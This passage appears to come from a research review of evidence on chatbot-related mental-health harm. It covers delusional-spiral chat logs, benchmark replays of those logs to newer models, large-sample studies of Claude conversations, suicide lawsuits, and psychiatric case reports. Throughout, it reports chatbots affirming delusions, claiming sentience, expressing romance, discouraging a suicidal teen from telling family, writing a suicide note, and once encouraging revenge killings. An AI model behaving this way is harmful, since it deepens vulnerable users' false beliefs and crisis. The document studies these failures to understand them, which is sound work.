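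In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user's false beliefs and the chatbot's replies strengthen each other. Some participants answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Delusions appear in all 19 cases because the team left out logs with no sign of them.

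The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. One person's logs make up 31% of all the messages, about 200 a day for 583 days, including the chatbot's replies. The main rates are averages across participants, so this person counts no more than anyone else.

The researchers, who included a psychiatrist and a psychologist, read through logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing a kind of message, such as one in which the chatbot claims to have feelings. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well every message matched each code from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages as context. A match required a score of at least 7 for most codes and at least 9 for those about harm.

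To check the labels, members of the team judged 560 messages without seeing the model's answers, three people to each message. The model agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time, a kappa of 0.566. The people agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.613. But the model's mistakes ran mostly in one direction. In the half of the check that used randomly chosen messages, it found 49 matches and the people found 25, so it probably overstates many of the rates. Some codes are much more trustworthy than others:

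| Kind of message | Average share of messages | Model's matches that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% of the chatbot's | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% of the chatbot's | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% of the chatbot's | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of the chatbot's | 9 of 12 |
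| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of the chatbot's | 13 of 14 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of the user's | 8 of 12 |

The first three rows belong to a wider group of codes for sycophancy. This group covers more than 80% of chatbot messages according to the paper's introduction, and more than 70% according to one of its captions. The group includes restating what someone has said, which good therapists do on purpose, so neither figure means that most replies were harmful. In the worrying pattern, the chatbot rephrased an idea, told the user how unusual it was and then claimed it would have enormous consequences. A chatbot told one user that an idea was the sort of thing that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP". The logs have no comparison group of contented heavy users, so they can't show how unusual such replies are.

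### Replies to love, despair and threats

All 19 logs contain romantic messages from the user, and 15 contain at least five. In the three messages after a romantic message, the odds that the chatbot would express romantic interest were 7.4 times the usual odds, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the usual. Part of the increase occurs because romantic roleplay contains many such messages from both the user and the chatbot, whoever started it. Still, the chatbot commonly went along with the romance instead of correcting the user.

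Two researchers read every user message that the model had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones. The table shows how often each kind of reply followed:

| Chatbot's reply | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act or, for suicide, referred the user to help | 56.4% | 16.7% |
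| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The 33.3% is doubtful. Another passage of the paper gives 17%, and the researchers checked the users' messages by hand but not all the chatbot's replies. In the 560-message check, people confirmed only three of the ten replies that the model had marked as facilitating violence and only three of the ten it had marked as discouraging it. The true share of replies that discouraged violence may therefore be even lower than 16.7%. These percentages also describe a handful of people, since only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages and only two sent five or more violent ones.

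Some replies were clearly dangerous. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill its employees. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and that he could then take revenge with her beside him.

### How a delusional spiral builds

The steps below combine several of the logs, and few users will have gone through all of them in this order.

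1. The user starts with an ordinary task. One participant wanted career advice, another was writing a screenplay and a third was discussing physics.
2. The chatbot enlarges the user's idea. It restates the idea, praises it and adds something the user hadn't claimed. In the physics case, the chatbot's mistaken explanation led the user to think they had invented a way to see into the future.
3. The user builds on the larger version. The next message takes the addition for granted. Both are now in the context window and influence the next reply.
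4. The chatbot takes on a personal role. It says that it is conscious, or in love, and the user can no longer doubt the idea without also doubting a friend.
5. Objections stop working. One user brought articles and the views of people they knew as evidence against the chatbot's claims. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger because of what they had discovered.
6. The belief carries over into new sessions. Several users developed rituals or coded messages to bring back "their" chatbot. One pasted the same text into chat after chat, which did the work of a memory feature.
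7. The user acts. One decided to notify space agencies, one began planning a wedding to a character the chatbot was playing, and one tried to create a church.

A fairly careful person can start to believe an unlikely idea because a chatbot keeps agreeing with it. To use invented numbers, suppose a user gives an idea a 1% chance of being right and assumes that the chatbot agrees with 90% of true ideas and 30% of false ones. On those assumptions, each agreement triples the odds that the idea is right, and after five the probability is 71%. But if the chatbot in fact agrees with 90% of all ideas, true or false, its agreement isn't evidence that the idea is right. The five replies also aren't independent, because each one draws on those before it.

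The tests with simulated users gave better evidence that users influence chatbots than that chatbots influence users. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the second kind of influence in the same 19 people's logs. They compared two statistical models of when each side endorses a delusion. One allowed influence in both directions, and the other left out the chatbot's influence on the user. With *LL* for the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits the data, the comparison gives

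χ² = −2 (*LL*_one-way − *LL*_two-way) = 2,988.49.

With three extra parameters, a value above about 16 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the two-way model fits far better. This is good evidence that users' delusional messages tended to follow the chatbot's, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot caused them. A manic episode that worsens over a night could lead to more delusional messages from both. The labelling model was also given the preceding messages, so it could have labelled a vague "yes, exactly" as delusional because of the reply before it, which would exaggerate the link.

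### Replaying the histories to newer models

Most of these conversations were with GPT-4o, which raises the question of whether later models would have replied better. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, selected 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the users, up to 20 messages long, and replayed them to 16 models. In the notation used earlier for simulated patients, the reply under test is

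*r*′ₜ = NewModel(*u*₁, *r*₁, *u*₂, *r*₂, …, *u*ₜ),

where every *u* is a real message from the user and every *r* is the original chatbot's reply. GPT-5.1 judges *r*′ₜ on 16 kinds of behaviour. The software then discards *r*′ₜ, and the next test uses the original reply in its place. The new model therefore never has to live with its own answers, good or bad.

This table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour, for some of the models:

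| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
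| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |

Each column covers a different set of stretches, chosen because the original chatbot had shown that column's behaviour in them. Across the four behaviours that the team groups as delusional, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Most of what remained was mystical talk about awakening and emergence, which appeared in 41.1% of GPT-5.4's replies to the stretches chosen for that behaviour. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion outright.

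Newer and larger models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate for the delusional group was 32.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A low rate can also be misleading, as with the small model Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely showed delusional behaviour but discouraged harm in only 5.0% of replies, the lowest of any model.

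More reasoning before the reply made little difference. An example from the larger Qwen model's written reasoning suggests a possible explanation. A user wanted to travel the world telling people to honour their AI's autonomy. The model wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense. It then labelled the conversation creative roleplay, though the user had given no sign of treating it as fiction, and replied as a being born for the mission.

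The rate for the delusional group was 86.2% in the original transcripts, but the drop from there isn't all due to newer models. The researchers had picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so any new replies would tend to look better. Even for GPT-4o itself, the rate was only 50.3% when rerun. ChatGPT's instructions and memory feature, which the replay leaves out, may also have contributed to the original replies.

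### The effect of 350 earlier messages

To test the effect of length, the team reran GPT-5.4 with more of the earlier conversation included before each stretch. With 350 earlier messages added (about 175 turns), its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The rate is calculated over all replies in stretches involving suicidal thoughts, including replies to messages that don't mention them, so it isn't the share of suicidal disclosures that GPT-5.4 ignored.

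A longer history also contains more bad replies to imitate. To separate this from length, the researchers fitted the equation

*y* = α + β₁ × (added messages / 100) + β₂ × (share of earlier replies with the same behaviour / 0.1) + error,

where *y* is 1 if a reply shows the behaviour and 0 if not. With the share of similar replies held constant, each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and expressions of love or friendship by about 6, and lowered the discouragement of harm by about 4. There was no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm.

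The replay isolates the effect of context by keeping the model and the user's latest message the same while varying the amount of earlier text. In ordinary records, this effect is harder to isolate because people who write more may be in a worse state.

One weakness is that the two rates for self-harm come partly from different conversations, because only long conversations have 350 earlier messages. *DelusionEval* includes versions with a fixed set of conversations for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm. The self-harm stretches also come from only six people.

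The replay can't show how the user would have reacted to a better reply. If GPT-5.4 tells a user that it has no feelings, the user's next message in the log still responds to GPT-4o's declaration of love. The real user might have argued, felt hurt, closed the chat or calmed down. For the same reason, the test may put a newer model in a position it would never have reached on its own. A model that had turned down the romance at turn 3 would not face a wedding plan at turn 90, though a user who was refused might have pressed harder.

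### Large samples of ordinary conversations

Anthropic has published two studies of people's chats with Claude. Both used Clio, an automated tool that classifies conversations, groups similar ones and summarises the groups, so that researchers can study patterns without reading individual chats.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) drew on 131,484 conversations with an emotional or psychological purpose, filtered from about 4.5 million. Claude resisted something the user said or asked for in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as when a user asked for dangerous weight-loss advice. Some longer counselling or coaching conversations turned into companionship, which the user hadn't come for.

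Users' tone became slightly more positive on average between their first three messages and their last three. Anthropic calls the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, but acknowledges that people may simply describe a problem first and then discuss it in more neutral words. Measuring tone would also be a poor way to detect the spirals in the 19 logs, because many of those users were elated. The study deliberately left out delusions and extreme use, so it does not contradict the findings from the logs.

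Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to the harms in question. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could lead people away from the facts or from their own values. The chatbot might confirm false beliefs, the user might hand over moral judgments to it ("am I wrong?"), or the user might let it make personal decisions and write the messages that carry them out. The sample was 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant chats, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from none to severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary:

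| What the conversation risked | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Handing over moral judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Handing over decisions and actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These are rates of potential harm. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief, or acted on one, appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Often the user had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and regretted it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because many people who regret following advice never return to the chat to say so.

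The overall rates understate the risk for anyone seeking personal advice, because about 40% of the conversations involved software development, where fewer than 1% had moderate or severe potential for harm. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had that potential.

Conversations that risked false beliefs usually got worse as they went on. The user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user added to the story, often with claims about what another person was secretly thinking or planning. Most conversations of the other two kinds stayed at the same level, as people came back with one decision after another. A language model drew these findings from group summaries that another model had written, so they are reliable for the general pattern but not for exact proportions.

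The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm were rated more favorably than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still tended to rate their conversations favorably. Ratings are therefore least useful for detecting harm that users can't recognize.

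Training on preferences does not necessarily make things worse. Sharma and colleagues used a reward model of the kind used to train Claude to score multiple replies to each of 360 difficult invented prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the share that were harmful. In the rated conversations, potential harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed, and the team could not identify the cause.

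The severe rates depend heavily on the classifier. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A "severe" rating meets it even if a person would have said "moderate". In the table, moderate risk of false beliefs is about five times as common as severe risk, so rating a small share of moderate cases too high could inflate the severe figure considerably. The classifier could also have rated some cases too low, because it was a Claude model judging Claude's conversations, and in the check on SIM-VAIL, models rated their own replies leniently.

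### What each kind of record leaves out

The 19 volunteers' logs show how harm unfolds, sometimes over more than a year, and journalists had confirmed what happened to some of them. But all the volunteers had come to harm, so we can't use their logs to estimate how common such spirals are among heavy users. People who recovered quietly, or who still believe what the chatbot told them, are unlikely to volunteer. The only medical information in the logs is what users mentioned.

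By contrast, a company sample such as a week of Claude conversations includes contented users as well as troubled ones, so researchers can use it to estimate how often problems occur. But Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so a person who pasted the same ritual text into 50 chats would look like 50 unconnected conversations, some of them harmless. Nobody knows what happened to these users afterwards, and researchers outside the company can't examine the chats. The rates also may not apply to other chatbots, which attract different people and behave differently.

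For these reasons the two sets of figures can't be combined. The 15.5% is a share of messages from people selected for harm, while the 1 in 1,300 is a share of conversations from users in general. Company estimates of psychosis count the users who show signs of it. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. That would help with access, but linking the records to people's later health would still require their consent.

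### Does length cause the harm?

In the 19 logs, long conversations and worrying messages go together. Moore and colleagues estimated how much conversation remained after each kind of message:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error.

Romantic messages were associated with more than twice as much remaining conversation, and claims of sentience with over 50% more. The equation compares messages at the same relative point in their conversations, and halfway through a chat of 1,000 messages there are 500 left, compared with 50 in a chat of 100. The result therefore mostly means that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. Romantic messages may prolong a chat, long chats may lead to romance, or loneliness may make both more likely.

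In the replay, GPT-5.4 gave worse replies to the same messages when more of the conversation came before them, so the tendency of troubled people to talk longer can't be the whole explanation. The replay doesn't show whether the length of the added text or its content made the replies worse. The added messages came from people in delusional spirals, and the equation adjusts for the chatbot's earlier behaviour but not for what the users wrote. Replacing those messages with 350 about cooking would separate the two effects. In the memory experiments by Jain and colleagues, unrelated conversation was enough to make two of the five models more sycophantic, so length alone may have some effect.

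Replaying conversations can't show whether those worse replies harm people. Cause could also run both ways in the same person. For example, someone at the start of a manic episode might write through the night, the long history might make the chatbot's replies worse, and those replies might give the person reasons to keep writing. To learn how much each part contributes, researchers would need logs from people who talked to a chatbot just as much and came to no harm. Neither the volunteers' logs nor the company samples include such a group.

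## Case reports, deaths and lawsuits

A chat log seldom shows a person's diagnosis or medication, or what their family noticed. Reports on individual cases can fill in some of this, but their reliability varies widely. In some cases a journalist or an outside psychologist has read the log, while in others the public has only the passages that one side quoted in a lawsuit.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In their summary, *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), the parents' lawyers at Tech Justice Law allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death.

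According to the complaint, as reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, Adam started telling ChatGPT about his mental health in November 2024, brought up suicide in January and made his first attempt in March. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, helped him write a letter and discouraged him from letting his family know. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, the chatbot allegedly asked him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

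In another alleged exchange, Adam wrote that he had tried to get his mother to notice evidence of an attempt, but she hadn't. ChatGPT replied that this felt like confirmation of his worst fears. A therapist could have acknowledged his hurt while questioning the idea that his mother didn't care, then helped him tell her what had happened.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also says the family quoted only selected excerpts. The Decoder reports that the company has given the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's excerpts against them.

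Both sides' numbers could be correct. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that the family's lawyers count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam, 1,275 by ChatGPT and 377 messages that OpenAI's systems flagged for self-harm. But a chatbot mentions suicide every time it names a suicide helpline, and its replies are usually several times as long as the user's messages, so a ratio of six to one means little without the text. The count of referrals is equally inconclusive, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline one evening and agree the next that nobody at home would understand.

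Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger even without ChatGPT. They also made him more vulnerable to a harmful reply. His history is therefore relevant to how much the chatbot contributed, but it doesn't rule out a contribution. The day after the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a Character.AI persona based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Her lawyers call it the first wrongful death case against an AI company over such a product. She alleges that he withdrew from ordinary life as his attachment to the character grew, and that the company designed its characters to produce such attachment.

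In their last exchange, the character urged Sewell to "come home to" it. This was dangerous because, according to the complaint, he had talked to the character about suicide before, though the line would be ordinary in a romantic roleplay. To take those earlier conversations into account, the chatbot would have had to break character and ask what he meant by coming home. That is harder for a companion app, which is built to stay in character, than for an assistant answering the same message.

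Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protects its chatbots' output. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this at that stage and let most of the case proceed. Character.AI has since settled, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026), so no jury has decided whether the app contributed to Sewell's death.

### Sophie Rottenberg

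Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents chose not to sue, so there is no complaint or legal defence. They gave NPR her ChatGPT log of nearly 1,800 pages, and NPR showed it to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity and was not involved in the case. MPR News published the resulting report, *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

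The log shows that Sophie mostly used ChatGPT as an assistant, for recipes, job applications and puppy names. She had also told it to act as a therapist called Harry. Over the autumn and winter she asked it about sleep, supplements and psychiatric drugs, including doses. When she told it she was having suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and listed steps such as seeing a professional, making a safety plan and calling a crisis line. It declined to write a suicide note for her, but later wrote the one she left for her parents.

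Many of these replies would pass a test that scores one message at a time. Whiteside criticizes the chatbot for answering Sophie's requests without attending to her state of mind. She would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, asking when they had come that day and what had happened just before. The chatbot recommended professional help, but Sophie already had a therapist, who had no idea that she was suicidal. Whiteside would also have wanted to know why Sophie wouldn't tell her therapist.

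Sophie's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes that without ChatGPT the people around her daughter would have seen more of this distress, and that Sophie might be alive. That is possible, but Sophie was deeply ashamed of being unwell and might have told nobody. The log isn't enough to tell which is right, but it shows that she was able to put her thoughts into words for months without her parents, her best friend or her therapist knowing. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and told NPR that it has since strengthened how ChatGPT responds.

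### A summary carried into a new chat

A person who survived a suicidal crisis in July 2025 published an account later that year of two chats with the same general-purpose chatbot. In the first, which lasted several days, the model disputed the writer's reasons for dying and suggested a therapist. When that chat reached its length limit, the writer asked for summaries and pasted them into a new one. There, the model presented suicide as the logical conclusion of the writer's reasoning and as a matter of personal freedom. The writer eventually felt pushed towards a decision that no longer seemed to be their own, and backed out.

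The writer didn't save the chats, so nobody can check the wording or the order of events, and people in crisis can misremember. But the account fits the memory experiments by Bensal and colleagues, in which notes tended to keep the user's belief and drop the assistant's objections. A summary of several days' argument about suicide could easily keep the user's detailed case for it and reduce the replies to "discussed other perspectives", so the second chat would have started from one side of the argument.

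This may be more worrying than a gradual decline within one chat, because a user has no reason to expect it. After the first chat, the writer had grounds to trust the chatbot, and the second chat looked like a continuation of the first.

### What psychiatrists have recorded

Clinicians can add an examination and a medical history to chat logs. *"You're Not Crazy": A Case of New-onset AI-associated Psychosis* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had been treated for depression, anxiety and attention deficit disorder, was taking a prescribed stimulant, and had been awake for about 36 hours. Her doctors had her chat logs, in which the chatbot first told her that it couldn't bring her brother back, then began to go along with the idea and assured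 her that she wasn't crazy. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication. About three months later, after another stretch of poor sleep, the delusions returned and she was readmitted.

The logs are strong evidence that the chatbot helped shape the belief. But sleep loss and stimulants can each bring on psychosis, and grief gave her a reason to want this particular belief to be true. Pierre and colleagues don't claim to know whether her heavy chatbot use helped cause the illness or was an early symptom of it. Nobody can tell which from a single case, particularly when the second episode also followed lost sleep.

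Some delusional spirals don't lead to hospitalization. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes how ChatGPT gave a woman named Micky Small a date and place to meet her soulmate. NPR saw the transcripts. When she checked the spot beforehand and couldn't find the bench ChatGPT had described, it said it had the location slightly wrong and named a beach a mile away. The missing bench was a good reason to doubt the whole story, but ChatGPT only corrected the location.

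For *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients of a Danish regional psychiatric service for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have done harm, most often by reinforcing delusions. In other cases, it may have worsened suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. They also found patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

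Thirty-eight out of 54,000 is about 0.07%, but this isn't the rate of harm. Clinicians didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so the notes mention them only when a patient or relative raised the subject or the clinician thought to ask, and many affected patients will be missing. Some of the 38 may also have been getting worse anyway and talked to a chatbot about it. Benefits are probably missing more often than harms, since clinicians have less reason to record a helpful chat. The study shows that psychiatrists are seeing both harms and benefits, but it provides little evidence of how often either occurs.

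### People who say a chatbot helped

Lonnie DiNello's account is better supported than most because the Boston Globe's *She was lonely and depressed. Her ‘beautiful little AI family’ changed everything* (2025) draws on transcripts she shared. In December 2024 DiNello, who lives in Connecticut and has a history of depression and suicidal thoughts, was spending her days in bed and felt that nobody wanted her around. The transcripts show ChatGPT responding kindly and urging her to contact friends. Over the following months she created a group of characters in ChatGPT, including three boyfriends and a son, and talked to them daily.

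She says she became more confident, saw friends more often and started drawing again. She also came off antidepressants under a psychiatrist's supervision. A friend of about thirty years told the Globe that he hears from her as often as before but worries about her less. A former therapist wrote that she had become calmer and more hopeful, and advised her to let the chatbot complement her relationships with people, not replace them.

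By the standard applied to the deaths, this is good evidence that she improved but weaker evidence that ChatGPT was the reason. She had a therapist and a psychiatrist throughout, and she started at a very low point, from which many people partly recover with time. She also asked her therapist to write the letter as proof that her work with ChatGPT had been effective. In the transcripts, she told her characters that she would rather live in their world, and one replied, "You're home." When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, she felt that she had lost them, and she cried with relief when the company restored it for paying users a day later.

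Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika (*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, 2024). About 30 of them (3%) reported that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Such reports deserve to be taken as seriously as a bereaved parent's, but they have the same weakness. Someone who got through a bad night with a chatbot doesn't know what they would have done without it.

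### Where the lawsuits stand

On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge grouped Raine and eleven other suits against OpenAI for joint handling (*Order Re*, 2026). He also paused them until the court assigned a judge to the group. OpenAI supported grouping the suits, and Adam's father opposed it. The plaintiffs include survivors and bereaved families.

At a hearing in July, lawyers put the number of coordinated suits over chatbot harm at about two dozen and expected at least 50, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, who adds that the litigation could last for years. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated suits before him, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old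 in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. Eight US states also sued OpenAI in October.

Much of the argument so far is about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to prove that a defect caused the harm but not that the company was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside those rules. The families argue that it is a product and that design choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are defects. Either way, they will have to prove that ChatGPT caused the harm.

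Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge in San Francisco allowed a suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut to continue alongside a related state case. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT fed a man's delusions before he killed his mother and himself. Google also faces suits over its chatbot Gemini, including one from a North Carolina couple whose 13-year-old daughter used it on a school laptop, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

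The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of harm because it depends on how many families look through a relative's phone or laptop, hear about the litigation and find a lawyer. All three become more likely as news coverage grows.

### How many deaths would occur anyway

When hundreds of millions of people use a product, some of them will die by suicide even if it has no effect on them. The expected number is

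expected deaths = number of users × yearly suicide rate.

The plaintiffs' petition to the San Francisco Superior Court gives 67.7 million weekly ChatGPT users in the United States in August 2025. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the suicide rate for 2023 at 14.1 per 100,000 people. Multiplying the two gives

67,700,000 × 14.1 / 100,000 ≈ 9,500 deaths a year,

or more than 180 a week. For the whole world, the 900 million users cited by MPR News and the World Health Organization's rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 give about 81,000 a year.

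These figures are rough, but the order of magnitude is enough to show the problem. ChatGPT users differ from the general population in age and sex, both of which affect the risk of suicide, and nobody has published a suicide rate for them. If one in ten of the 9,500 Americans had used ChatGPT for emotional support, roughly Pew's figure for adults in general, 950 deaths a year would leave behind a log of personal troubles. The true number could well be higher, because people in severe distress are more likely to use chatbots this way. Many of those logs would mention suicide. A family that finds one learns something terrible about how the person felt, but we would expect such logs to exist whether the chatbot did harm, did good or made no difference.

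The same arithmetic doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe. If it raised suicide risk among its American users by 1%, it would cause about 95 more deaths a year, nearly three times the number of coordinated lawsuits. That increase would be too small to notice in national statistics, since suicides in the United States rose by about 2,200 between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A 1% reduction would prevent about 95 deaths a year and be just as hard to detect, and there would be no logs or lawsuits to draw attention to it.

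A chatbot might also help many people a little and seriously harm a few, leaving the total number of suicides unchanged. So even a clear fall in suicides among users would not show that ChatGPT was not to blame for Adam Raine's death. A court has to decide what happened to one person, and that can't be determined from the overall suicide rate.

### What could show cause

The first evidence to examine is the complete transcript, which can show who first raised an idea, whether the chatbot gave dangerous information, and whether it encouraged or discouraged contact with other people. If someone had decided to tell a parent and dropped the plan right after the chatbot advised against it, that would be much stronger evidence of the chatbot's influence than a large number of messages about suicide. Excerpts aren't enough, because one log may contain a hundred sensible replies and a few disastrous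 ones.

Timing helps to show whether heavy chatbot use contributed to a person's decline or resulted from it. If the person's sleep, mood and relationships were stable before heavy use began and deteriorated afterwards, the chatbot is a more plausible cause. If the deterioration came first, the use may be a response to it. Medical records, messages to friends and phone data could date these changes without relying on anyone's memory.

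For effects across many people, researchers need a comparison group. They could take 200 people who died and 200 living people of similar age, sex, diagnosis and history of attempts, then look at both groups' chatbot use. With invented numbers, if 60 of those who died and 40 of the others had held long emotional conversations with a chatbot, the odds ratio would be

(60 × 160) / (40 × 140) ≈ 1.7,

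meaning that the odds of such use were 1.7 times as high among those who died. Some of that difference could remain even if chatbots did nothing, because two people with the same diagnosis may not be equally desperate, and the more desperate one may talk to a chatbot more.

A better comparison might use only people who had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's weekly estimate suggests that there are many of them, and nearly all survive the week. Researchers could compare those who got a good reply with those who got a poor reply to a similar message. Chatbot replies are partly random, so this would be partly a natural experiment, although the user's earlier messages also affect the reply.

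Sudden changes to a model offer another opportunity for study, since they reach stable and unstable users on the same day. OpenAI could in principle have compared crises among heavy users before and after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. But a simple count of crises would mix any benefit from safer replies with any harm from the change itself. DiNello's distress at losing her characters suggests that the change may have harmed some attached users.

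## Clinical trials of chatbots as treatment

Nobody can say how Lonnie DiNello would have fared without ChatGPT, but researchers can estimate a chatbot's effect on a group of people by randomly assigning some to use it and others to receive something else. The two groups should then be similar in other ways, so a difference between them at the end is probably due to what they received. Most of these trials have tested therapy chatbots, and how well the chatbot does depends heavily on what the other group received.

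### The Therabot trial

In March 2025 Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published the first randomized trial of a generative therapy chatbot, one whose replies come from a language model instead of a script. They recruited 210 American adults through social media advertisements. All had marked symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The team gave 106 of them the chatbot, Therabot, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

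According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder. The team measured depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal, gives the changes in both groups:

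| Time since the start | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 |
| 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 |

People on the waiting list therefore improved about half as much as those given the chatbot. If 7.93 points is a 51% fall, Therabot's users started at about 15.5 points. A waiting-list group with the same starting score would have improved by 27%, so about 24 of the 51 percentage points would be attributable to Therabot.

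Researchers often express such differences as an effect size,

*d* = (difference between the groups' averages) / (standard deviation),

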